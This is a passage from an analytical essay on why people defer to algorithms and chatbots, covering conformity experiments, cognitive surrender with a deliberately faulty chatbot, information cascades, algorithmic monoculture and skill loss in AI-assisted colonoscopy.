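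Even the highest of these rates is below Asch's. But to answer correctly, the workers had to disagree with only one piece of software, with no one watching them, so it is surprising that the highest rate came so close.

Different behaviour can produce the same rate of accepting wrong labels. Suppose 100 workers each see ten wrongly labelled pictures, and together they accept 200 of the 1,000 labels. Twenty of them may have accepted every label without looking at the pictures while the other 80 accepted none, or all 100 may have looked at every picture and deferred to the label twice. Only in the second case would workers have conformed, because the 20 who didn't look had no judgement of their own to go against.

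Workers were also more likely to follow wrong recommendations from an algorithm than identical ones from people. Because the recommendations were identical, the workers must have been responding to the source, either because they thought an algorithm was more accurate or because they found it harder to contradict. In the robot studies mentioned earlier, by contrast, people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, possibly because a robot in a laboratory has no authority, whereas an algorithm on a work platform seems to represent the employer.

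### What discomfort explains

Liel and Zalmanson's main evidence for normative pressure is that discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partially *mediated* over-reliance. A mediation analysis splits the effect of one variable on another into the part that runs through a third variable and the part that doesn't.

Suppose workers follow wrong labels on 20% of pictures when the labels come from an algorithm and 10% when they come from people. Workers also report 2 points more discomfort, on some scale, at disagreeing with the algorithm. Among workers with the same source of advice, each extra point of discomfort goes with 2 percentage points more following. The analysis then divides the 10-point effect like this:

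total effect (10) = effect through discomfort (2 × 2 = 4) + remaining effect (6)

Mediation is partial when the effect through discomfort and the remaining effect both differ from zero. In this example, discomfort accounts for two-fifths of the effect. The rest could come from believing that the algorithm is more accurate, from inattention, or from social pressure that a question about discomfort doesn't measure.

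The part of the effect attributed to discomfort is also open to interpretation. A worker who thinks the algorithm may well be right will probably feel uneasy about contradicting it, because she fears making a mistake. Her discomfort is then a symptom of informational influence, and the analysis would wrongly count it as normative. If she reports her discomfort after answering, she may also be using it to explain her answer. To show that discomfort causes people to follow the algorithm, an experimenter would have to change the discomfort itself, for instance by hiding from everyone whether a worker had disagreed.

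Liel and Zalmanson found that workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. This counts against the idea that everyone who followed the AI was confident it was right, since confident workers would have no reason to follow it less when the label mattered more. Workers may have known the right answer and given it once something important depended on it, or they may have started looking at the pictures properly. The finding fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't show whether workers had conformed out of discomfort or inattention.

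### Reasoning problems with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven objective problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test's questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer, but the answers are easy to check. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

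In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation with every answer.

The table shows how often people answered correctly in this experiment and in a later one that tested incentives and feedback. The columns for the chatbot include questions on which people could have consulted it but didn't.

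| | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

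The 79.8% figure overstates how many right answers people gave up. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that each question already tempts people to give, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It suggests that people lost about three in ten of their right answers because of wrong advice, and a larger share on the questions where they consulted the chatbot. Participants didn't record an answer before opening the chatbot, so the data don't show how many of them overruled a judgement they had already made.

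Participants could reasonably have expected a well-known chatbot to be good at short arithmetic puzzles, and no one told them that the experimenters had made it wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. Even with the faulty chatbot, people averaged about 51% correct over the two kinds of question, compared with 46% without it. But their deference is harder to justify because the answers were easy to check. For example, adding 10 cents to $1.10 is enough to show that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

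The chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 percentage points, and those with the chatbot by about 26.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often. If people used the chatbot mainly to save effort, one might expect a time limit to increase its use, though typing a question also takes time.

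In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without incentives or feedback. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

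However, these participants were also much better at solving the problems alone, so they had more right answers of their own to replace the chatbot's wrong ones. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 42.4% without the chatbot to 30.7% in the ordinary group, and from 64.2% to 45.5% in the group with incentives and feedback. Each group lost between 27% and 30% of its right answers. These percentages are rough because accuracy without the chatbot was measured with only one question per participant. But they suggest that the incentives and feedback worked mostly by improving people's reasoning, and may have done little to stop wrong advice from misleading them.

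These experiments involved little of the social pressure that Asch created. Participants chose whether to open the chatbot, and nobody was there to disapprove if they ignored it. In the first experiment, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Evidently, trusting an adviser or failing to check its answers can lead people to follow it often, even without social pressure.

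### Experts who already had the right answer

Wrong advice did much less damage in a trivia contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Twenty-three experienced players competed in nine teams, each with two AI teammates in every game. On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw the two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer for points. The humans were right at first in 666 cases, and they switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of them.

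That rate isn't comparable with those of Asch or Liel and Zalmanson, whose participants had nobody agreeing with them. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI had given the same right answer as the humans. In the other 62, neither AI agreed with the humans, who gave up their right answer 8 times (12.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 23%, which overlaps most of the range Liel and Zalmanson found.

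One would expect the players to resist wrong answers better than crowd-workers do, because they knew the subject, discussed each answer with human teammates and had seen the AIs make mistakes. In one game, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

The answers to the trivia questions were also far from obvious, so even the teams that gave up a right answer may have been sensible to do so. When neither AI agreed with them, teams that had been confident in their right answer abandoned it in 5 of 56 cases, and teams that had been unsure abandoned it in 3 of 6. People who treat advice as evidence should give way more often when they are unsure, but six cases are too few to show that these teams did.

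Support from an AI could also keep a team from correcting its mistake. In 31 cases, the humans were wrong, one AI agreed with them, and the other gave the right answer. The humans failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of those cases, compared with 2.0% of the other cases in which they were wrong and at least one AI gave the right answer.

### Reasons a worker might have for clicking "bus"

The worker's task is to supply the label that the platform wants, and she can't tell from the picture which label that is. Those who call her irrational assume that the picture determines which label she should give.

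She may suspect a hidden labelling rule. For example, the platform might have cropped the photograph from a larger one and want the label for the main object in the original. She could then be certain that she sees a bicycle and still think that "bus" is the right response. If she is paid only for labels that match the platform's, she should follow the algorithm if she thinks it more than 50% likely that such a rule makes "bus" correct, but not if she has only a vague suspicion.

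A worker who sees an absurd suggestion may also doubt that she has understood the instructions, since people generally assume that whoever gives them a hint means it to be useful. Asch's participants could similarly have wondered whether he really meant them to compare length, or whether they were looking at the lines from a bad angle.

Fear of losing work gives her a different kind of reason to follow the algorithm. On many crowdwork platforms, a customer can refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and a worker with too many rejections loses access to other jobs. Suppose she has an 84% chance of being right when she disagrees with the algorithm, as in the earlier calculation, and earns 6p for a right label. Following the algorithm then costs her an average of (0.84 − 0.16) × 6p, or about 4p. If disagreeing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a rejection that would cost her 50p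 in future work, following saves her an average of 5p, so she does better by clicking "bus" even though she is fairly sure it is wrong.

By the same calculation, if she would pay more than 4p to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing, she does better to follow the advice at these stakes. But if she learned that a wrong label could cause someone £1 of harm, and cared about that harm as much as her own loss, following would cost 68p more. This would explain why Liel and Zalmanson's workers conformed less when they thought their decisions mattered.

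Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer (2006), in *A Nonconformist Account of the Asch Experiments*, offer a related defense of Asch's participants. In their view, a participant wants to tell the truth, but also to take other people's claims seriously and stay on good terms with them. Someone who mostly gives their own answer but sometimes the group's may be trying to respect all these aims at once. This fits the finding that people who went along with Asch's confederates did so only about half the time. This explanation applies less easily to algorithms, because a worker doesn't need to stay on good terms with an algorithm, though she may want to seem cooperative to the people who run the platform.

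These reconstructions show that following the algorithm could be reasonable, but not that the workers had these reasons. Zalmanson found that people followed because they believed in the algorithm's superior capabilities, which suggests that many had a simpler reason. That belief is hard to defend for long when the pictures are clear. If an algorithm were right 95% of the time, it would have only about a 1% chance of mislabeling exactly three of ten clear pictures. A worker who has noticed three such mistakes should therefore trust its next surprising label much less than the first, unless she takes the strange labels as signs of a hidden rule.

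### Separating what people answer from what they believe

A worker who clicks "bus" on an algorithm's advice may still believe that she is looking at a bicycle. If so, the algorithm has changed her answer but not her belief, and she can't be accused of believing something against plain evidence. Possible explanations for her answer differ in what she believes and in what would make her stop following the algorithm.

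| Why she clicks "bus" | What she thinks the picture shows | What should make her stop |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't look | She has no opinion | Having to give her own label first |
| She thinks the algorithm sees better | A bus, or she isn't sure | Seeing its poor record on clear pictures |
| She suspects a hidden rule | A bicycle | Instructions that rule it out, with examples |
| She fears rejection of her work | A bicycle | A guarantee that disagreement won't affect pay or future work |
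| She feels uncomfortable disagreeing | A bicycle | An answer that nobody can compare with the algorithm's |

An experimenter could randomly assign workers to these changes and compare how often they follow wrong labels. Private answers would remove both the discomfort of disagreeing and the fear of having work rejected, so the experimenter would need another group whose work can't be rejected but whose disagreement is still visible. If that group followed wrong labels much more often than the group with private answers, this would be better evidence of normative influence than asking workers whether they felt uncomfortable.

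It would also help to ask workers what the picture shows and, separately, which label the platform should record. A worker who suspects a hidden rule can answer "bicycle" to the first question and "bus" to the second without contradicting herself. If a worker believes the algorithm, she will answer "bus" to both, but she might also do so because she feels uneasy about disagreeing with it. The first answer should therefore be private.

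Workers could also label the same pictures a week later without advice. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023), reporting on a study by Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, says it is unknown whether an adviser's influence lasts after the adviser is gone. A worker who goes back to "bicycle" probably never believed "bus", although she might have believed it briefly and changed her mind when she saw the picture again. If she still says "bus", she has either come to believe it or remembered her earlier answer, and the experimenter could tell which by showing her new pictures of bicycles.

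The case for calling a worker irrational is strongest when she has looked at the picture, knows the labelling rule, faces no penalty and comes to believe "bus" only because the algorithm said so. It is also fairly strong when she doesn't look even though looking would have been worth the effort, but then her fault is carelessness. Following rates of 8.8% or 26.5% don't show how many workers fit either description.

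## What happens when many people defer to the same algorithm

Following an algorithm can be the best choice for each person and still leave the group worse off. A person who adopts the algorithm's answer stops contributing their own evidence, which others could have used.

### Nine officers and a vote

Suppose nine loan officers judge the same application and the bank goes with the majority. Each is right on 65% of files, repayment and default are equally likely, and the officers' errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five officers are, so we add the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right:

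21.9% + 27.2% + 21.6% + 10.0% + 2.1% ≈ 83%

The bank then gives all nine officers a formula that is right on 80% of files, with errors independent of theirs. When an officer disagrees with it, the formula has a 68% chance of being right, so he should adopt its answer. Doing so raises his own accuracy from 65% to 80%. But if all nine do this, their votes are always identical, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

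The group does best when a few officers follow the formula and the rest don't.

| Officers who adopt the formula's answer | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% |
| 1 | 85.6% |
| 2 | 86.2% |
| 3 | 84.6% |
| 4 | 81.9% |
| 5 or more | 80.0% |

The formula is more accurate than any single officer, so the majority vote improves when one or two officers give its answer instead of their own. Once five of the nine officers follow it, its answer always wins, however the other four vote.

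The bank could do even better by collecting nine independent opinions and counting the formula's answer separately. By Bayes' rule, the formula's answer should get about 2.2 times the weight of one officer's opinion. The bank would therefore follow the formula when the officers split five to four, and follow the majority when six or more officers agree. This method is right about 88% of the time.

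The example depends on the size of the group. A majority of seven such officers would be right 80% of the time, no better than the formula, while a majority of 25 would be right about 94% of the time. It also depends on the officers voting on the same application. If each officer decides different applications alone, their judgments are never combined, so the bank gets more applications right when they all follow the formula.

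Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the officers read the same documents and probably had similar training. Suppose that on a fifth of files they all get the same impression, which is right 65% of the time, and that they judge the other files independently. The majority is then right on 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 82.8%, or about 79%, of files. In this model, the vote is no more accurate than the formula once the officers share an impression on about 16% of files. A bank that wants to know whether having every officer defer to the formula reduces its accuracy therefore has to measure how often its officers make the same mistakes.

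### The same mistake at every bank

Shared errors can also harm people when nobody takes a vote. Suppose an applicant who would repay applies to nine banks and needs only one loan. If each bank judges independently and is right 65% of the time, the chance that all nine refuse her is 0.35⁹, or about 1 in 12,700. If all nine use the same formula, which is right 80% of the time, the chance is 1 in 5. The formula makes each bank less likely to refuse her wrongly, but if one does, the others will too.

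The shared formula looks much better for lenders. An applicant who would default has a 98% chance of getting a loan somewhere when nine banks decide independently, but a 20% chance when they share the formula. Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones therefore depends on whether wrongly rejecting or wrongly approving applicants does more harm, and to whom.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call reliance on one shared algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they showed that it can make firms worse off even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

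For example, two firms choose from the same 100 candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm hires one person, and the firms choose in random order. Each firm's own judgement ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, independently of the other's, while the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. If a list doesn't rank her first, she could be anywhere further down it, so she is almost never second. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

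| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own judgement | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both rely on their own judgement. If the algorithm misses her, the firm that chooses second uses the same list and misses her too, whereas an independent judgement would have a 50% chance of finding her. As with the nine officers, the pair does best with a mixture. When one firm uses the algorithm and the other doesn't, one of them hires her 85% of the time.

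Using different algorithms would help only if they made different mistakes. Two formulas fitted to the same credit records could easily misjudge the same applicants.

### How a line of people can all be wrong

Economists studied a similar loss of information before algorithmic advice was common. In an *information cascade*, each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies earlier people. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip and can see which restaurant earlier people chose. All the tips are equally reliable.

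Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B. That leaves only the 51% chance that A is better, so she chooses A as well. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing new from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone behind him. All 100 eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

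A's slight initial advantage isn't essential. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) develops a similar model in which the two options start out level. Suppose a company asks one bank after another for a loan, and each bank can see whether the earlier ones lent but not why. The company is equally likely to repay or default, and each bank's loan officer has a private impression that is right 65% of the time.

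1. The first officer lends if his impression is favourable and refuses if it isn't, so his decision reveals his impression.
2. The second officer can add this to her own impression. If the two conflict, they cancel out, and we can assume that she goes with her own.
3. If both have lent, the third officer knows of two favourable impressions. An unfavourable one of his own would cancel only one of them, leaving a 65% chance of repayment, so he lends whatever he thinks of the company.
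4. The fourth officer learns nothing from the third's decision and faces the same choice, as does everyone after her.

If the first two officers disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade on the wrong answer begins at the third bank whenever the first two officers are both wrong, and the probability of that is 0.35², or about 12%. Every later bank then makes the same mistake, even if the next 98 officers all have correct impressions.

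Other wrong cascades start later in the line. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of this research, give the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer when each person's evidence is right with probability *p*:

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For these officers, it is 78%. If a tied officer tosses a coin instead, as in the 1992 model, the figure falls to about 69%, because the second decision then reveals less about what the second officer thought.

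An officer late in the line should therefore copy, since copying makes him right 78% of the time, compared with 65% if he decides alone. But if 100 officers could see one another's impressions, the later ones would be right more than 99% of the time. Banerjee calls the harm that each copier does to those behind them a *herd externality*. Nobody in these models is protecting a reputation, unlike the managers who copied one another to avoid looking incompetent.

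A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose two banks have lent, 50 more have copied them, and a newspaper then publishes an unfavourable report that is as reliable as one officer's impression. The report cancels one of the two favourable impressions behind the cascade. The next officer with an unfavourable impression is now undecided, so his own opinion affects his decision again.

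Copying also hides less information when people's actions reveal how sure they are. As the 2021 survey explains, a yes-or-no decision conceals most of what a person knows, but if actions vary with every small change in belief, people who decide later can work out the evidence behind them. If each bank published the interest rate it would charge, and that rate rose with the bank's doubts, lending would no longer hide the third officer's unfavourable impression.

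### A shared algorithm compared with a line of copiers

When people copy those before them, the outcome depends on who goes first. Order makes no difference with a shared algorithm, because everyone gets the same answer directly from it. Cascades therefore produce haphazard errors, while an algorithm may repeatedly get the same sort of case wrong. If the formula handles seasonal income poorly, applicants with seasonal work will face the same error at every bank, every year, until someone corrects it.

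That regularity also makes the algorithm's errors easier to find. A tester can compare its answers with known outcomes, and one correction helps every user. Nobody can correct a cascade this way, because the next one will start with different people.

Agreement is weak evidence when decision-makers copy each other or defer to the same formula. Fifty banks in a cascade may be relying on only two banks' impressions, and fifty people who defer completely to one formula are only repeating its answer. Someone who treats fifty matching decisions as fifty independent confirmations will be far too confident.

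Cascades can also determine which algorithm becomes widely used. If two banks test a formula and buy it, a third may reasonably give their choices more weight than its own disappointing test. The formula could then spread through an industry based on two trials, and its popularity would look like a long record of success.

### Whether people copy too much

In laboratory versions of these models, each participant gets a private clue about which of two states is true, sees some earlier guesses and earns money for guessing correctly. If people generally tended to conform too much, they would abandon their own clue too readily.

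Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and found the opposite. A participant who wants to be right should go against their own clue as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right (odds above 1:1), but the average participant did so only when the odds against the clue were greater than 2:1. An earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker (2008), reports that when following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have earned, only slightly more than by choosing at random.

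Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object to how Weizsäcker estimated the odds. The experimenters had told participants how reliable their clues were, but Weizsäcker's method estimated this reliability from how often the clues turned out to be right in the data. Suppose clues are right two-thirds of the time, but happened to be right only 5 of the 12 times that one rare situation came up. The estimate would suggest that participants should have ignored their clues, although anyone who knew the true reliability might have had good reason to trust them.

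Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's data.

| | Weizsäcker's estimate | With the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the clue is wrong at which people start to go against it | 68% | 61% |
| Right choice made when following others was better | 44% | 60% |

A threshold of 61% corresponds to odds of about 1.6:1, so participants still stuck with their own clues longer than they should have. But the mistake cost them less than you would expect from Weizsäcker's figures. They earned 87% of their potential earnings when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own clue. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite a later experiment of theirs, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias towards one's own clue nearly disappeared.

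Both analyses fit the earlier finding that people usually move less than they should towards advice, and neither supports the idea that people generally conform too much. But averages can hide mistakes in opposite directions. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) found this in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* when they varied the quality of the clues.

In the main experiment, some participants made public guesses using clues that were right two-thirds of the time. Others saw these guesses and had their own clues, which were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. Those with the weakest clues relied too much on their own clues. Those with the best clues should always have followed them, but on average they went against their clue when opposing guesses outnumbered supporting ones by at least four. This group would have earned more without seeing anyone else's guesses.

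People with the better clue probably counted each matching guess as a separate clue, but later guessers had copied earlier ones, so a run of matching guesses reflected at most two clues. A clue that is right two-thirds of the time gives odds of 2:1, so two separate clues give 4:1 and four give 16:1. A clue that is right 86% of the time gives about 6:1, so it should outweigh two of the weaker clues but not four. March and Ziegelmeyer's further experiments suggest that misreading what guesses reveal was part of the problem. However, people with the best clues also gave in too readily when they could see the other clues directly, so they must have been combining the evidence badly as well.

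The worker looking at the bicycle has much better evidence than the loan officer. She resembles the participants with stronger clues, who copied too much, and he resembles those with weaker clues, who copied too little. The comparison is loose, since an 86% clue is far less certain than a clear photograph and the participants were following people, not an algorithm. But it suggests that people may adjust too little for the quality of their own evidence, which would lead them to defer too often on easy tasks and too rarely on hard ones.

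### Training an algorithm on answers it suggested

Deference can also affect the algorithm itself. Suppose the platform trains the next version of its algorithm on the labels its workers submit, and the current version labels every cargo bicycle as a bus. If workers accept the wrong label on 20% of these pictures and correct it on the rest, most of the new training labels will be "bicycle", and a new version that learns the most common label will get these pictures right. If workers accept the wrong label on 60% of the pictures, most will be labeled "bus", and the new version will repeat the mistake.

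Retraining tends to remove only the errors that people can see. This is a problem for the case for deference, because people have the best reason to defer on hard tasks, where they are least able to correct the labels used in retraining.

Deference also inflates the algorithm's measured accuracy when a platform scores it by agreement with the labels workers submit. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and workers accept all of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is then 80% + 0.6 × 20%, or 92%. A worker who is right 85% of the time on her own would see this figure and defer, although she is more accurate than the algorithm. If every worker always deferred, the measured accuracy would be 100% however bad the algorithm was.

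The platform could avoid this by having people label a random sample of pictures without seeing any advice. Each hard picture would need several independent labels, for the same reason that nine officers do better than one. Loans are partly protected, because whether an approved applicant repays does not depend on what the officer thought of the formula's forecast.

### Losing the skill to check

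People who defer to an algorithm for a long time may also get worse at the task. The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Doctors often measure its quality by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

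*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then switched the tool on for colonoscopies on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool's introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the tool in place. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

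| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

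The study didn't randomize doctors' exposure to the AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the fall. Patients in the later period were younger, with a median age of 59 against 62 before, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from the rest, so it may not have removed the whole effect of age. The later group also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate.

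The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have spent less time on each, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that this missing information could matter a great deal. She also finds it unclear whether all the later examinations without AI had been randomly assigned to go without it.

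In the last row of the table, the detection rate with AI was lower than it had been before AI was introduced, though chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 points. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that AI could not make up for it, but a change in patients or workload would explain the low rates with and without AI equally well.

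Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without the AI. That would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss in skill.

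Whether such a loss would outweigh the benefits depends on how often the AI is available. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, and past use of it lowers detection by 6.0 points when it is off, patients as a whole benefit if it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors working without AI may already have been affected by using it. In their own study, detection was lower after the AI arrived whether it was on or off, so by those figures no amount of use would bring a gain.

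Lost skill also makes shared errors harder to catch. An expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's reactions to the study warned that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. If doctors everywhere use the same tool and become less able to notice what it misses, their supervision will be weakest for the errors that are repeated most widely.

### Whether a person has to count these costs

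None of these drawbacks makes the algorithm less likely to be right about the case at hand. If the formula is more accurate than the officer, he should still believe its forecast, even if eight colleagues believe it too. The drawbacks do affect what he should do, but how much depends on what he can know and what avoiding them would require.

Avoiding information cascades can be expensive. Suppose two banks have lent to a company, and a loan officer at a third bank has an unfavourable impression of it. He has a 65% chance of being right if he lends, but only 35% if he refuses in order to show later banks what he thinks. His bank would be paying for information that benefits its competitors, and could reasonably object.

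Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in line might agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Everyone could expect to gain from this rule, even though people near the front would lose by it when their turn came. The herd externality is therefore mainly a problem for whoever sets the rules to solve.

The first two of the nine officers to follow the formula improve the vote, and the next three make it worse. An officer who doesn't know how many of his colleagues are following it can't tell whether his own deference would help or hurt, so it would be unfair to blame him for being the fifth.

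An officer can often act on the formula's answer and still record his own. This takes almost no extra work if he has already read the file, and it gives the bank the independent opinions it needs. But an officer who is asked for his own opinion and submits the formula's answer instead has no excuse, because he knows the bank will count his vote as separate evidence when it isn't.

A doctor has a much stronger duty to keep up her skills than someone who uses a translation app on holiday has to keep up their French, because she can foresee that some of her later patients will need her to work without the AI or to notice its mistakes. However, if the AI helps, switching it off for practice would disadvantage today's patient for the sake of future ones. A hospital could avoid that by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, where missing an adenoma doesn't harm anyone.
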